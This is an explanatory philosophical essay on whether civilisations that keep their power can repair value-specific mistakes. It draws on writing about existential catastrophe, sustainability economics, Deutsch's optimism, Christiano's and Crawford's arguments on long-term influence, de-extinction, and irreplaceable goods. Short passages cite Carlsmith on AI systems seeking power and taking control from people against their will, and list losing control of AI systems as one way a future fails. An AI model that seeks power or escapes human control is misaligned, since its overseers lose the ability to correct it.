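# Whether Human Power Makes Value Robust: Repairable Mistakes and Irreversible Losses

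## What does it mean to say that human power makes value robust?

Some writers on the long-term future of humanity hold that a good future is hard to lose as long as people keep their power. They argue that people who still have energy, resources, time and competence can correct a mistake about any particular good. On this view, the catastrophes to fear most are those that take away these means. The claim is part of a wider discussion, mostly among philosophers and charitable funders, about which disasters would damage everything that comes after them.

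Two imagined civilisations have been damaged in different ways. The first is rich, and its hospitals, farms and universities all work, but it has stopped making music. No child learns an instrument, and hardly anybody minds. The second loves music as much as any people ever has, but it has lost its farms, its power stations and most of its population. The survivors sing in the evenings and spend the day looking for food.

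Many people would call the loss of music the smaller loss, even though the rich civilisation has no music at all and the ruined one still has songs. This is partly because the rich civilisation has lost one good and kept medicine, science and a comfortable old age, while the ruined one has lost a large share of nearly everything, including music. People also expect the loss of music to be easier to reverse. If the people of the rich civilisation ever want music again, they can train teachers, build instruments and have orchestras within a generation. The survivors in the ruined civilisation would first have to rebuild agriculture, industry and a population large enough to run them, and their love of music would not speed that up much. So even a person who cared only about music might prefer the rich civilisation if she expected its people to take up music again, and the argument is about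 whether she would be right to expect that.

### Power, mistakes and values

Power, in this argument, means the general means to shape the world, and it has four parts: energy, material resources, time and competence. Energy includes the fuel that runs workshops and the food that sustains the people in them. Material resources are land, metal, timber and machines. Time matters because some repairs are slow. Training a violinist takes about ten years, and regrowing a forest takes much longer. Competence is the ability to turn the other three into results, and it covers skills, science and the institutions that let strangers work together. A civilisation can run short of any one of these. For example, survivors in a country full of coal and iron ore may have nobody who can run a steelworks.

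Carlsmith (2021) describes power similarly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which examines the risk of people losing control to advanced AI systems. He cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as examples of what people can do to their surroundings and other species cannot. He attributes the difference mainly to people's abilities to plan, learn, communicate and cooperate, which they use within the culture and technology they inherit. He also expects capable planners of many kinds to seek power, because power helps them pursue whatever objectives they have. The argument about value depends on power being useful for many different ends, as when the same means can build a concert hall, a nature reserve or a courthouse.

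Humans can hold power in this sense whatever their goals, and holding it does not make them good. Carlsmith does not assume that it is always right for humans to keep power. He worries about AI systems taking it from them against their will.

A value-specific mistake leaves power intact but loses or neglects one kind of good, such as music, wilderness or fairness. Nobody has to do anything wicked or even make a decision, because a society can let a good lapse or never develop it. The silent civilisation has made a value-specific mistake. If its quarrel over music had become a war that destroyed the power stations, the damage would not have been value-specific, because the civilisation would also have lost the means of repair.

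The argument concerns human-relevant values, meaning goods whose presence in the future depends on what people do, experience or protect. Wilderness counts, although no human made it, because people can clear it or leave it standing. So does the welfare of animals that live alongside people. The pleasures of a distant alien species that never meets us do not count. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, draws nearly the same line by defining the "value of the future of humanity" as the amount of value that would disappear if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. Because this is a difference between two scenarios, it includes effects on animals but not the aliens' pleasures.

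Here, value is robust if a future is likely to reach it despite mistakes and setbacks. The argument does not establish which things are good, and a reader can replace music with happiness, beauty, justice or knowledge without changing it.

### The repair argument

The claim that people who keep their power can correct value-specific mistakes may be called the repair argument. It sounds like a single thought, but it needs four separate things to go right:

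1. The lost good can be remade or replaced.
2. Power survives or returns.
3. Those who hold power come to see the mistake and want to correct it.
4. Nothing stops them from changing course.

The silent civilisation shows how some of these conditions can hold while others fail. Condition 1 requires that there still be something to bring back. If every score and recording has perished, the old symphonies may be gone, but new music of equal worth could replace them, which the condition allows. A value-specific mistake leaves power intact by definition, but Condition 2 also requires that power last until somebody uses it for the repair, which may be centuries later, or recover if a disaster strikes in the meantime.

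Condition 3 requires that the people who could reopen the concert halls notice that something is missing and care enough to act. These people, "those who hold power", may be a small part of the population. Condition 4 covers the case in which these people notice and care but still cannot correct the mistake, because an earlier arrangement of institutions or technology prevents it. Writers on the subject call this lock-in, a state of values, institutions or control over resources that is practically impossible to leave.

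The argument has a strong and a weak version, which are easy to confuse. The strong version says that people who keep their power will *always* correct their value-specific mistakes. It needs all four conditions to hold in every case, so a single good that nobody can remake, or a single mistake that its makers never come to regret, is enough to refute it. The weak version says that people will *usually* correct these mistakes. It only needs the four conditions to be likely, so a few such cases don't refute it.

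The four conditions have to be likely to hold together, which is a stronger requirement than each being likely on its own. Suppose each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. Then all four hold about 66 per cent of the time, which is a fair reading of "usually". At 80 per cent each, all four hold only about 41 per cent of the time, so repair fails more often than it succeeds even though each condition is likely. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why a general feeling that people tend to sort things out does not amount to the weak version.

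Both versions are claims about where a civilisation ends up, not about whether anyone is compensated for the years before the repair. If the silence lasts a century, the people who live in that century go without music, whatever happens afterwards.

This argument is a reconstruction from the work of several authors who hold parts of it or similar views, and no single canonical text lays it out this way. Paul Christiano, in *Why might the future be good?*, expects people with long-term altruistic values to gain influence over time, so he worries more about disruptions than about changing anyone's values. Holden Karnofsky, in *Flow-through effects*, written for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, thinks general human empowerment is likely to bring improvement on many dimensions, though in *empowerment and catastrophic risk* he treats global catastrophic risks as a possible counterpoint.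 Neither view amounts to the four conditions, since Christiano is forecasting whose values will win influence and Karnofsky is generalising about progress.

### Existential catastrophe

If human power makes value robust, then permanently losing that power should rank among the worst things that could happen. The term in the literature for an event that bad is "existential catastrophe", which means an event that destroys most of the long-term potential of humanity or its descendants, whether or not anyone dies. "Potential" is difficult to interpret, and the repair argument looks quite different depending on how one reads it.

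Greaves shows that human extinction is neither sufficient nor necessary for existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and an end that came as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. It would also not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species, or gave way to successors with the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Greaves therefore narrows the relevant event to the *premature* extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

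Extinction is not necessary either. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging; a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people miserable; and extreme climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime with perfect surveillance that rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody starves. The regime does most of the damage in this example, even though the eruption causes the extinction.

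For Greaves, an event qualifies if it is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She notes that this benchmark works only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some theories of population ethics give little weight to lives that never begin, and some people think humans harm other animals so much that early extinction would be an improvement. People with these views would need another benchmark, though they might well agree that a permanent global tyranny qualifies.

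One reading of "potential" identifies it with the value of the best future still open, so a catastrophe happens when the best case gets drastically worse. Greaves objects that hardly anything literally closes off a future, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everybody back. Her more practical objection is a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A global dictatorship takes over and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is around a 1 per cent chance that somebody overthrows it. The best future still open is about as good as before, so on this reading almost no potential has been lost.

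The alternative is to define potential as the expected value of the future, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the best future is worth 100, and the expected value before the takeover was 60. Under the dictatorship, the future is worth 2 unless humanity escapes, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would restore the expected value to 60. The expected value is now 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 60, or about 2.6. It has fallen by about 96 per cent, although the best future still possible is worth 100.

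Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed the expected-value definition largely for this reason, writing that "potential isn't binary". The definition can also be applied to later events. If the regime takes over and escape becomes impossible a century later, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes, each destroying most of the expected value that remained. If humanity does escape, the takeover was still a catastrophe, and the escape is the opposite, which they call an existential eucatastrophe.

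Greaves makes the definition exact. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if event C were to happen, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction. She suggests 90 per cent, and allows that 50 would also be reasonable. The probabilities are the ones that the available evidence supports, and "if C were to happen" has a causal meaning. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and the public later finds out. The discovery is terrible news, and anyone who merely updated on it would sharply lower their estimate of the future. But it did not *make* the dictatorship permanent, so the takeover counts as the catastrophe and the discovery does not.

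Her preferred version also requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise, the definition would include a hypothetical case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which everything returns to normal.

For the repair argument, the choice between the two readings is a choice between what people *could* do and what they *would* do. The best-future reading assumes that people could reach the best future if a path to it exists, so only the path's existence matters. The expected-value reading depends on how likely they are to take it. Greaves also considers a compromise, which measures potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. She rejects it on the grounds that many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act that well.

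Suppose the silent civilisation's future is worth 100 with music and 80 without, ignoring what it loses while the silence lasts. If music has merely gone out of fashion and has a 95 per cent chance of returning, the expected value is 99. If the people with power regard music as a vice and the chance is 5 per cent, the expected value is 81. Both civilisations have the same instruments in storage and the same best future, so they are equal on the best-future reading. On the expected-value reading, the first has lost 1 point and the second 19. Neither loss comes near Greaves's threshold, but conditions 3 and 4 account for nearly all of the difference between them.

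## Why would people who keep their power be able to repair their mistakes?

The best case for the repair argument has to draw on several fields. Economists have explained how one good can replace another, and a physicist has argued that only physical law limits what people can learn to do. These arguments concern what people *could* repair. In his account of who will hold influence in the far future, Christiano gives a reason to think that they *would*.

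### Replacing what is gone

*An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (Solow, 1992) asks what people owe to later generations, given that they cannot avoid using up some of the Earth's oil and ore. Solow, an economist, answers that they owe "a generalized capacity to produce economic well-being". With rare exceptions, people do not owe their descendants any particular thing, so they may use up a resource as long as they leave something equally useful in its place. This capacity includes machines, natural resources, technical knowledge, education and skills, which are nearly the same as the parts of power.

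Solow reasons from a simplified economy that has a fixed stock of some resource, say oil, and needs at least a little of it to produce anything. Each year its people decide how much oil to burn and how much of their output to invest. Net national product is the year's output minus the wear on machines and the value of the oil used up. At the right prices, it equals the highest level of consumption that people could keep up forever. It also equals the interest on society's whole stock of capital, if "capital" covers everything that people can build up or run down, including knowledge. So sustainable consumption will not fall as long as the total stock of capital does not.

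Suppose the stock is worth 1,000 and the interest rate is 3 per cent, so people can consume 30 a year indefinitely. One year they burn oil worth 10. If they invest 10 in machines or schools, the stock is still worth 1,000 and their children can also consume 30 a year. If they spend the 10 on banquets, the stock falls to 990 and everyone afterwards can consume only 29.7 a year. Hartwick's rule, named after the economist John Hartwick, is to invest the full value of the depleted resource, net of extraction costs.

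This adds to the repair argument the premise that most goods have substitutes. People value most resources for what they do, so something else that does the same job is just as good. If the same is true of symphonies, new ones can replace old ones, as long as people can still train composers and feed orchestras.

Solow assumes, without trying to prove it, that labour, machines and renewable resources can always replace oil, though at a rising cost. If they couldn't, he says, the economy would be like a watch that can be wound only once. He makes exceptions for things like Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial, which people want to keep for their own sake. Supporters of "strong sustainability" think that nature contains many more such exceptions.

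Solow's reasoning is also harder to apply to music than to oil because his sums depend on prices. He admits that market prices are a poor guide and that economists would have to estimate the right ones, with some guesswork. For oil this is a technical difficulty, since people with almost any values want fuel. But in the silent civilisation hardly anybody wants music. An accountant there would value the last violin teacher's skills at close to zero, and would record a gain if she retrained as an engineer. The accounts would show society's capital intact or growing while music disappeared. Following Hartwick's rule would therefore preserve the means of repair, but the accounts wouldn't show that anything needed repairing. Solow also asks only that each generation have the *option* of being as well off as the one before, which people may not use.

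### Learning how

If the silent civilisation wants music again, it may find that nobody remembers how to make a violin. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that this kind of ignorance is never a permanent obstacle. In the central passage, reproduced in the newsletter post *Travelling at the speed of light*, he divides every conceivable change to physical objects into three kinds. Some never happen because the laws of nature forbid them, such as sending a message faster than light. Others happen by themselves, such as the formation of stars from hydrogen. The rest, such as turning raw materials into a radio telescope, happen only where the right knowledge exists, in brains or in genes. Deutsch therefore thinks that no physically permissible change is beyond the reach of every possible technology.

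Deutsch argues for this by contradiction. Suppose no law of nature forbids some change, but technology could never bring it about, whatever people knew. The change's failure to happen would then be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that all such regularities have explanations, and that the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. But then a law of nature would forbid the change, which contradicts the assumption. A critic could deny that every regularity has an explanation, though that would be an awkward position for a scientist.

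Deutsch adds the premise that only physical law can prevent people with sufficient means from gaining the knowledge they need for a repair. They can still fail if their means are insufficient, because knowledge does not replace the other parts of power. He applies the dichotomy to changes made "in a given time with given resources", so a change may be achievable with some resources and physically impossible with fewer. For example, no amount of knowledge will produce a thousand-year-old forest in an afternoon. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012), which proposes to restate physics in terms of which tasks are possible and which are not, gives another example. Making a single Higgs particle from hydrogen is a simple task to describe, but the simplest machine that could do it may be an accelerator kilometres across.

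Physical law may also rule out more repairs than people expect. Deutsch notes in *Constructor Theory* that the laws of physics forbid most conceivable transformations, and his framework allows a task to be possible when its reverse is not. For example, people can turn work entirely into heat, but the laws of thermodynamics prevent them from turning all of that heat back into work. So even if people can destroy something, it may be impossible to restore. If the only copy of a musical score has burned, whether anyone can recover it depends on what traces are left, and Deutsch's dichotomy does not settle that.

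In Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that "all evils are due to lack of knowledge" and that only the laws of physics can prevent people from creating that knowledge. He does not expect a perfect world, and thinks that progress comes through piecemeal and tentative improvements. The commentary *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* explains his view that people can solve their problems but are not guaranteed to do so.

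Deutsch's optimism is harder to extend to motive, because people who lack a motive may not know that they have a problem. People who want a violin and cannot make one do know, and will look for a solution. If a society that has given up music is ignorant of something valuable, then its indifference is also a lack of knowledge, and Deutsch's optimism should apply to it. But its members do not miss music, so they have no particular reason to start looking.

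### Remedies that arrive in time

The means people use to repair their mistakes can also destroy the people themselves. Karnofsky (2013) lists seven risks in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*: more powerful weapons and other technologies, natural pandemics, climate change, a failure to keep innovating, scarcity of a key resource, natural disasters such as asteroids, and an oppressive government that gains control of much of the world. Growing power makes some of these worse. For example, new technology could help an oppressive government monitor its citizens, though it could also help others defend themselves.

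Two months later, in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*, Karnofsky argued that faster development is still probably safer. In his view, development helps people predict and survive asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and hardly makes them more likely. Faster progress may let somebody design a deadly synthetic virus sooner, but he argues that it also brings forward the means to cope with one, so the world spends fewer years exposed to the dangers people create.

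Suppose a new technology carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year until people find a remedy. If the remedy takes 50 years, the chance of a disaster before then is about 40 per cent. If everything develops twice as fast, the remedy takes 25 years and the chance falls to about 22 per cent. It falls only because the risk in this example builds up with each year. If each new invention carries its own risk instead, faster development produces the same inventions in fewer years and the total risk stays the same.

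Karnofsky's claim is about development in general, and he accepts that particular technologies can increase risk on balance. He also accepts that slower progress could be safer when people have identified a danger before it is technically possible and have a promising plan that needs time. In 2013 he knew of no compelling example of this. He thought that most such plans would be easier to make once the danger was concrete, and that much of the total risk came from dangers nobody had yet imagined, which people could prepare for only through general competence.

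This argument assumes that remedies tend to follow dangers closely enough for people to keep their power, and it rests on a long record of rising living standards. That record deserves some weight, but a civilisation that had lost its power would be poorly placed to compile one, so survivors would find a good record whether the risks had been small or large. The argument is also more about keeping power than about correcting particular mistakes. Karnofsky hopes that development will bring more wisdom, empathy and altruism, but he also worries that a long stagnation might change people's values if they stopped seeing their living standards rise. A civilisation could then keep all its power and become less inclined to use it well.

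### The cost of waiting

Even if repair is likely, it may take a very long time. This delay seems unimportant under a standard calculation used by writers on the long-term future. They originally used it to ask whether people should hurry to settle other star systems or first make sure that they survive to do so.

Let V be the value of the whole future, spread evenly over T years. A delay of d years then costs V × d/T. Reducing the risk of losing the entire future by one percentage point gains 0.01 × V. The two are equal when

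d = 0.01 × T.

If galaxies lasted a billion years, reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. They last several billion years, so it is worth a longer delay.

The loss from a delay seems small compared with the chance of losing the whole future, but it is still enormous in absolute terms. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

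The same arithmetic applies to repairs. The silent civilisation's future was worth 100 with music and 80 without. If the silence lasts for a thousand years out of a billion, the civilisation loses one-millionth of those 20 points, or 0.00002 points. A one-in-five-million chance of extinction would be just as bad. On these figures, a person who could either end the silence tomorrow or reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million should reduce the risk and let later generations restore the music.

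This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that value should be added up across all times and people, and that future value counts as much as present value. Someone who discounted the future at 1 per cent a year would think that the first hundred years contained about 63 per cent of everything that matters, and would therefore see a century without music as a very long delay. Delay is also more serious on views that count only the interests of people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do, because people who die before the repair never benefit from it.

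Even with those assumptions, the calculation holds only if the repair is certain to come eventually. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance in each century that the mistake becomes permanent. Over a thousand years that adds up to about 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of 20 points is 0.2 points, which is ten thousand times the direct loss from the silence. So a long delay matters little only if a civilisation is very unlikely to get stuck with its mistake. People who think a mistake could become permanent have a reason to correct it early, even if they care nothing for those who live through the delay.

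### Wanting to repair

None of this gives anyone a reason to bring music back, so the repair argument also needs a premise about motive. *Why might the future be good?* makes the most developed attempt to supply one. Christiano contrasts two pictures of a good future. In the first, people want the best for themselves and bargain with each other, and the world is good because their lives are good. Music might return because somebody wanted to hear it. In the second, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world better, so somebody might bring music back for others to have. Christiano puts most of his hope in the second picture.

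Christiano doesn't think competition will weed out altruists. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever their goals. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people will do these things as readily as someone who hopes to fill it with copies of himself (later writers call a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption). Natural selection therefore gives selfish aims no special advantage, but it does favour patience, because patient people save more, may have more children as a way of influencing the future, and use their political influence on institutions that will outlast them.

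Compound interest shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose patient families own 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent. The patient families will own half of all wealth after about 470 years, which is a short time compared with the billions of years in the delay calculation.

History does not look much like this, and Christiano gives two explanations. The first is that animals, and to a large extent people, do not work backwards from distant goals, so evolution has had to give them short-sighted drives instead. The second is value drift, his term for people's inability to pass on their values reliably. Each generation starts with new values, and a foundation that hires new staff slowly takes on the values of the population it hires from. In the example, the patient families' wealth grows by about 28 per cent relative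 to everyone else's in each 25-year generation. Their share shrinks if more than about 22 per cent of their wealth passes to impatient heirs each generation and none comes the other way, and a loss of that size may not be unusual.

Christiano expects the drift to weaken if people learn to choose their successors' values directly, which he thinks machine intelligence might make possible. A reader pointed out that he was assuming people would build such systems in time and give them altruistic values. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition, but he put the probability that people would handle it above 50 per cent and below 90.

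If patient people end up with the most influence, the future depends on what they want. Christiano observes that people tend to reason more generously about the far future, that most dislike the idea of locking in hasty values, and that their concern seems to widen once they have met their basic needs. He admits that these observations are mostly of academics and intellectuals. He guesses that a future shaped by humanity's long-term preferences, with successful bargaining, would be worse than one shaped by his own values by "perhaps a factor of 10", but probably not by a factor of 1,000.

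Christiano calls this "only modestly" worse. But if his own values would produce a future worth 100, humanity's would produce one worth 10. That loss is as large as Greaves's threshold for existential catastrophe, even though nothing catastrophic would have happened. People would have kept their power and would see nothing to repair. So Christiano's optimism is compatible with a future far better than extinction but still far from the best one available.

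Christiano also thinks that altruists would produce most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. This requires each unit of resources in their hands to do more than 99 times as much good as a unit in anyone else's. He argues that selfish people have little motive to create large new populations or to make sure that new minds can be happy, so most resources might end up supporting automation that experiences nothing. Readers who do not value large populations may find the ratio far too high. If it is right, there is reason for hope because a small group of altruists would be enough, though it is worrying that nearly everything would depend on that group keeping its share.

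### How much of Christiano's argument survives

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examines this argument for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering on a vast scale. He divides it into three premises:

1. People who care most about the long-term future will have more influence over it than other people.
2. The values of these people are, on the whole, only modestly worse than Christiano's.
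3. If people with values like Christiano's have most of the influence, the future will be good.

He calls the people in the first premise longtermists, and everyone else shorttermists. Those who also share Christiano's values are *aligned* longtermists. To follow their fortunes he uses the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how groups grow and shrink within a population:

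dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads by raising children or persuading others, and f̄ is the average rate across all groups. A group that spreads faster than average increases its share.

If there are only aligned longtermists and shorttermists, and the longtermists always spread faster, their share approaches 100 per cent. If they start at 1 per cent and their spreading rate is 50 per cent higher than the shorttermists', they reach about 60 per cent after ten steps, which could be years or decades. If their rate is only 10 per cent higher, they take about 16.5 steps to reach 5 per cent according to the equation, though Crawford gives 7, which seems to be a slip. In this simple case the model supports Christiano.

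The first premise is doubtful because influence does not depend only on patient accumulation. Crawford points out that aligned longtermists have reasons to avoid radical actions, since they take large stakes seriously, know how little they can predict, and suspect that their own values may be mistaken. Shorttermists are less inhibited, and may reshape institutions for their own benefit with effects that last for centuries. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have had large long-term effects whether or not anyone intended them.

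If the claim is about averages over a thousand years, I don't think this refutes it, because one far-reaching decision by an impatient person does not stop patient people from saving. An impatient group could stop them, though, by doing something irreversible while patient people are still a small minority. Christiano accepts this possibility in his reply to a reader, where he says that a short-sighted competitor could win in the long run only by some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. So the first premise holds conditionally, in that patient people will gain influence if they can pass on their values and if nobody ends the competition early.

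These two conditions are in tension. While values drift, patient families cannot be sure of keeping their gains. If people find a way to stop the drift, those gains can accumulate, but the same method would let people pass on a mistaken value unchanged for as long as they liked. Christiano answers that most people approve of reflection, so a faithful copy of their values would include a willingness to revise them. That may be true of the academics he knows, but it is less likely to be true of everyone who would use the method.

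Fanatics are the main threat to the second premise. They count as longtermists because they have a vision of the distant future and are prepared to work for it, and selection for patience favours them too. In Crawford's example, aligned longtermists begin as 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, a fanatical group begins at 0.2 per cent and spreads at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The aligned longtermists peak at just over 20 per cent of the population, when the fanatics already make up about half, and then decline.

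Crawford does not think a fanatical group would keep up such a lead for ever, and he constructs a case in Christiano's favour. Aligned longtermists start with 5 per cent of the population and spread steadily at a rate of 1.5, while each fanatical group starts with 9.5 per cent. At any moment, one fanatical group is spreading at a rate of 2 and the rest are shrinking at a rate of 0.8. Although some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the aligned longtermists, they still come to outnumber the fanatics because no group's boom lasts.

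Much therefore depends on how often fanatical movements boom. Crawford argues that careful, impartial concern for others may appeal to more people than fanaticism does in peaceful and prosperous times, but that fanatical movements recruit well when people are frightened and want to belong to something, as the Nazis did in the 1930s. The motive premise therefore depends on the survival of power, because a disaster that weakened a civilisation could also increase the share of survivors who would use their remaining power badly. Even a small group can seize control if it is ruthless enough, although aligned longtermists may also gain influence through better judgement and a willingness to compromise.

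I think the second premise fails as a general claim about patient people. The selection argument cannot support it, because its central point is that selection does not favor some aims over others. Christiano needs separate evidence that most patient people are fairly generous, and he offers only tentative observations about the people he knows. Crawford acknowledges that he does not show that fanatics will win. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign the probabilities. This leaves the weak version of the repair argument without the support it needed here, since "usually" is a claim about probability.

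The third premise is less safe than it looks. Crawford lists several ways in which well-meaning people could fail even with all the influence. They might build powerful AI systems that do not share their values, pass on their values and later find that they no longer endorse them, or come into conflict with aliens. He adds that there are many more ways for a future to go badly than to go well.

Some of these failures damage the repair argument more than others. Losing control of AI systems or losing a war with aliens could take away people's power, and then there may be nobody left to make repairs. People who discover that their values were mistaken can try again if they still hold power and haven't already made commitments they can't reverse. The third premise therefore remains plausible for people who keep both their power and their freedom to change course. But Christiano cannot use it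 as independent evidence that mistakes get repaired, because it is plausible only if they usually do.

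## Which losses can no amount of power undo?

Even generous people with plenty of power cannot repair a loss if the good is impossible to remake or replace. Condition 1 of the repair argument can fail in this way for three main reasons: people may lack the information needed to remake the good, physical law may put it out of reach, or people may have valued it as a particular thing, so that even a perfect copy would be something else. The weak version of the argument can survive many such losses if they make up only a small part of what the future could contain.

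### Missing information

If the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, no amount of money can recover how it sounded or what its stories were about, because there is no record to study. Her descendants could still invent a new language with as many words and as subtle a grammar. If related languages survive, linguists can compare them and work out some features of their common ancestor, but not the words that only the dead language had.

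Biologists who want to bring back an extinct species face a similar problem, with DNA in place of recordings. The best-known attempt is by Colossal Biosciences, which in April 2025 presented three pups as dire wolves, a species that died out about ten thousand years ago. *Giant, flightless bird is next target for de-extinction company Colossal Biosciences* (Hunt, 2025) describes how the company's scientists used ancient DNA to decide how to edit the grey wolf genome, and then cloned the result. They reported 20 edits in 14 genes, in a genome of more than two billion letters.

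Most geneticists thought that Colossal's "dire wolf" pups were modified grey wolves, according to *Az óriásfarkas után a dodó feltámasztásán dolgozik a Colossal* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit. The dire wolf belongs to a different genus, and Colossal eventually conceded that it uses the name only informally. The edits gave the pups some of the dire wolf's traits, such as its size, but did not restore the rest of its genome, the variety of a wild population, or anything that young dire wolves learned from their parents.

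Colossal has even less to work with for the dodo. Geneticists usually find the genes behind a trait by comparing many genomes from the same species, but few dodo genomes survive, so the company built an AI system to look for links between DNA and skull shape in more than 70 living bird species. Colossal Biosciences' *Colossal Accelerates the Full Dodo De-extinction Pipeline* (2026) lists 653 stretches of DNA that may affect beak size and 1,698 that may affect beak thickness and breadth. The company acknowledges it has not yet shown that any of them causes these traits. If experiments confirm some of them, it may edit them into the Nicobar pigeon, the dodo's closest living relative.

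Like the linguists, Colossal is filling gaps with evidence from relatives. This should work best for features that depend on the same genes in many birds, and worst for features unique to the dodo. The result might be a pigeon with a dodo's beak, but nobody could check whether its calls or courtship matched the dodo's.

For some purposes this would not matter. Colossal is also trying to produce mammoths by editing Asian elephant skin cells, making embryos from them and implanting the embryos in surrogate mothers, according to NPR's *Colossal Biosciences breeds controversy while trying to revive mammoths* (2026). The company describes the intended animal as "a cold-resistant elephant" with the mammoth's core biological traits, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Are dodos and mammoths coming back from extinction?* (2026). If such an animal could fill the mammoth's ecological role on the tundra,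 it would be an adequate replacement for anyone who cared only about the tundra.

People can also be wrong about what is beyond recovery. When Vesuvius buried a library at Herculaneum in AD 79, the heat turned its papyrus scrolls to charcoal, and later attempts to unroll them often destroyed them. Since 2023 researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages from scrolls that are still rolled up, which is possible because the ink survived. Greater power therefore makes fewer losses permanent, but only where some trace remains.

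### Out of reach

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, which limits how far a signal leaving the Earth today can ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that it could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Nothing people do from now on can affect anything further out. The observable universe extends to 46.4 billion light years, so people could affect less than 5 per cent of its galaxies.

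The reachable region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them pass out of reach each year. People then lose the chance to do anything there, though the galaxies themselves are unaffected. Ord estimates that waiting a million years before setting out would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range. The share would rise to about 2 per cent after 100 million years and about 20 per cent after a billion. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain within reach, because gravity holds that group together.

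Three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of what people could reach, and Ord argues that the proportion is usually what matters. As with delayed repairs, a tiny improvement in either the chance of survival or what people did in each galaxy would justify a year's wait. On his figures, the loss from waiting is irreversible, but it stays small unless people wait for hundreds of millions of years.

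The figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. If its density varied but the expansion kept accelerating, people could still reach only a finite number of galaxies. Other kinds of variation would give very different results. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026), a review of recent observations, reports a mild mismatch between the standard model and the combined data, and surveys alternatives in which dark energy evolves. The exact losses are therefore less certain than the figures suggest.

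### Particular things

Even complete information would not always make a loss repairable. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, discusses a poem in which Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned a row of poplars felled beside the Thames near Oxford. People have replanted the poplars twice since then, and a walker there today can see much the same view as Hopkins did. The replanting has repaired the loss if Hopkins loved having poplars by that stretch of river, but not if he loved those particular trees.

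The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when people could replace them with something more valuable. In his view, people often have good reason to value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not only for the amount of value in it. He adds more briefly that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit themselves.

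The bias has a limit, which Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses as a formula. Let x be the value of an existing thing apart from the bias, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that the existing thing gets for being the particular thing it is. People should replace it only when

y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose an ancient forest is worth 100 and its extra weight is 20. People should then replace it only with something worth more than 120. If they cut it down and grow an equally good forest, they recover the 100 but lose the 20, and it appears that no amount of power can undo that loss.

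Bader objects that the new forest will also be a particular valuable thing once it exists. If it too has an extra weight of 20, people have lost 120 and gained 120, so in hindsight there is no net loss. This objection supports the repair argument, because it implies that a civilisation could replace every forest it had and end up with as much value as before.

Bader also shows that the bias can remove the reason to correct a mistake. Suppose that people could replace the original forest with one worth 110 or one worth 125, and that the extra weight is always 20. They should choose the forest worth 125, since the other is not enough of an improvement to justify felling the original. But if they wrongly choose the one worth 110, they and their descendants should keep it, because replacing it would gain only 15.

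He suggests that Cohen would do better to say that existing things have a status people ought to respect, rather than extra value. On that view, felling the forest remains wrong whatever people plant afterwards. People can therefore do wrong in ways they cannot later repair, but it does not follow that the future will be worse, because the wrong is not a shortfall in the future's value.

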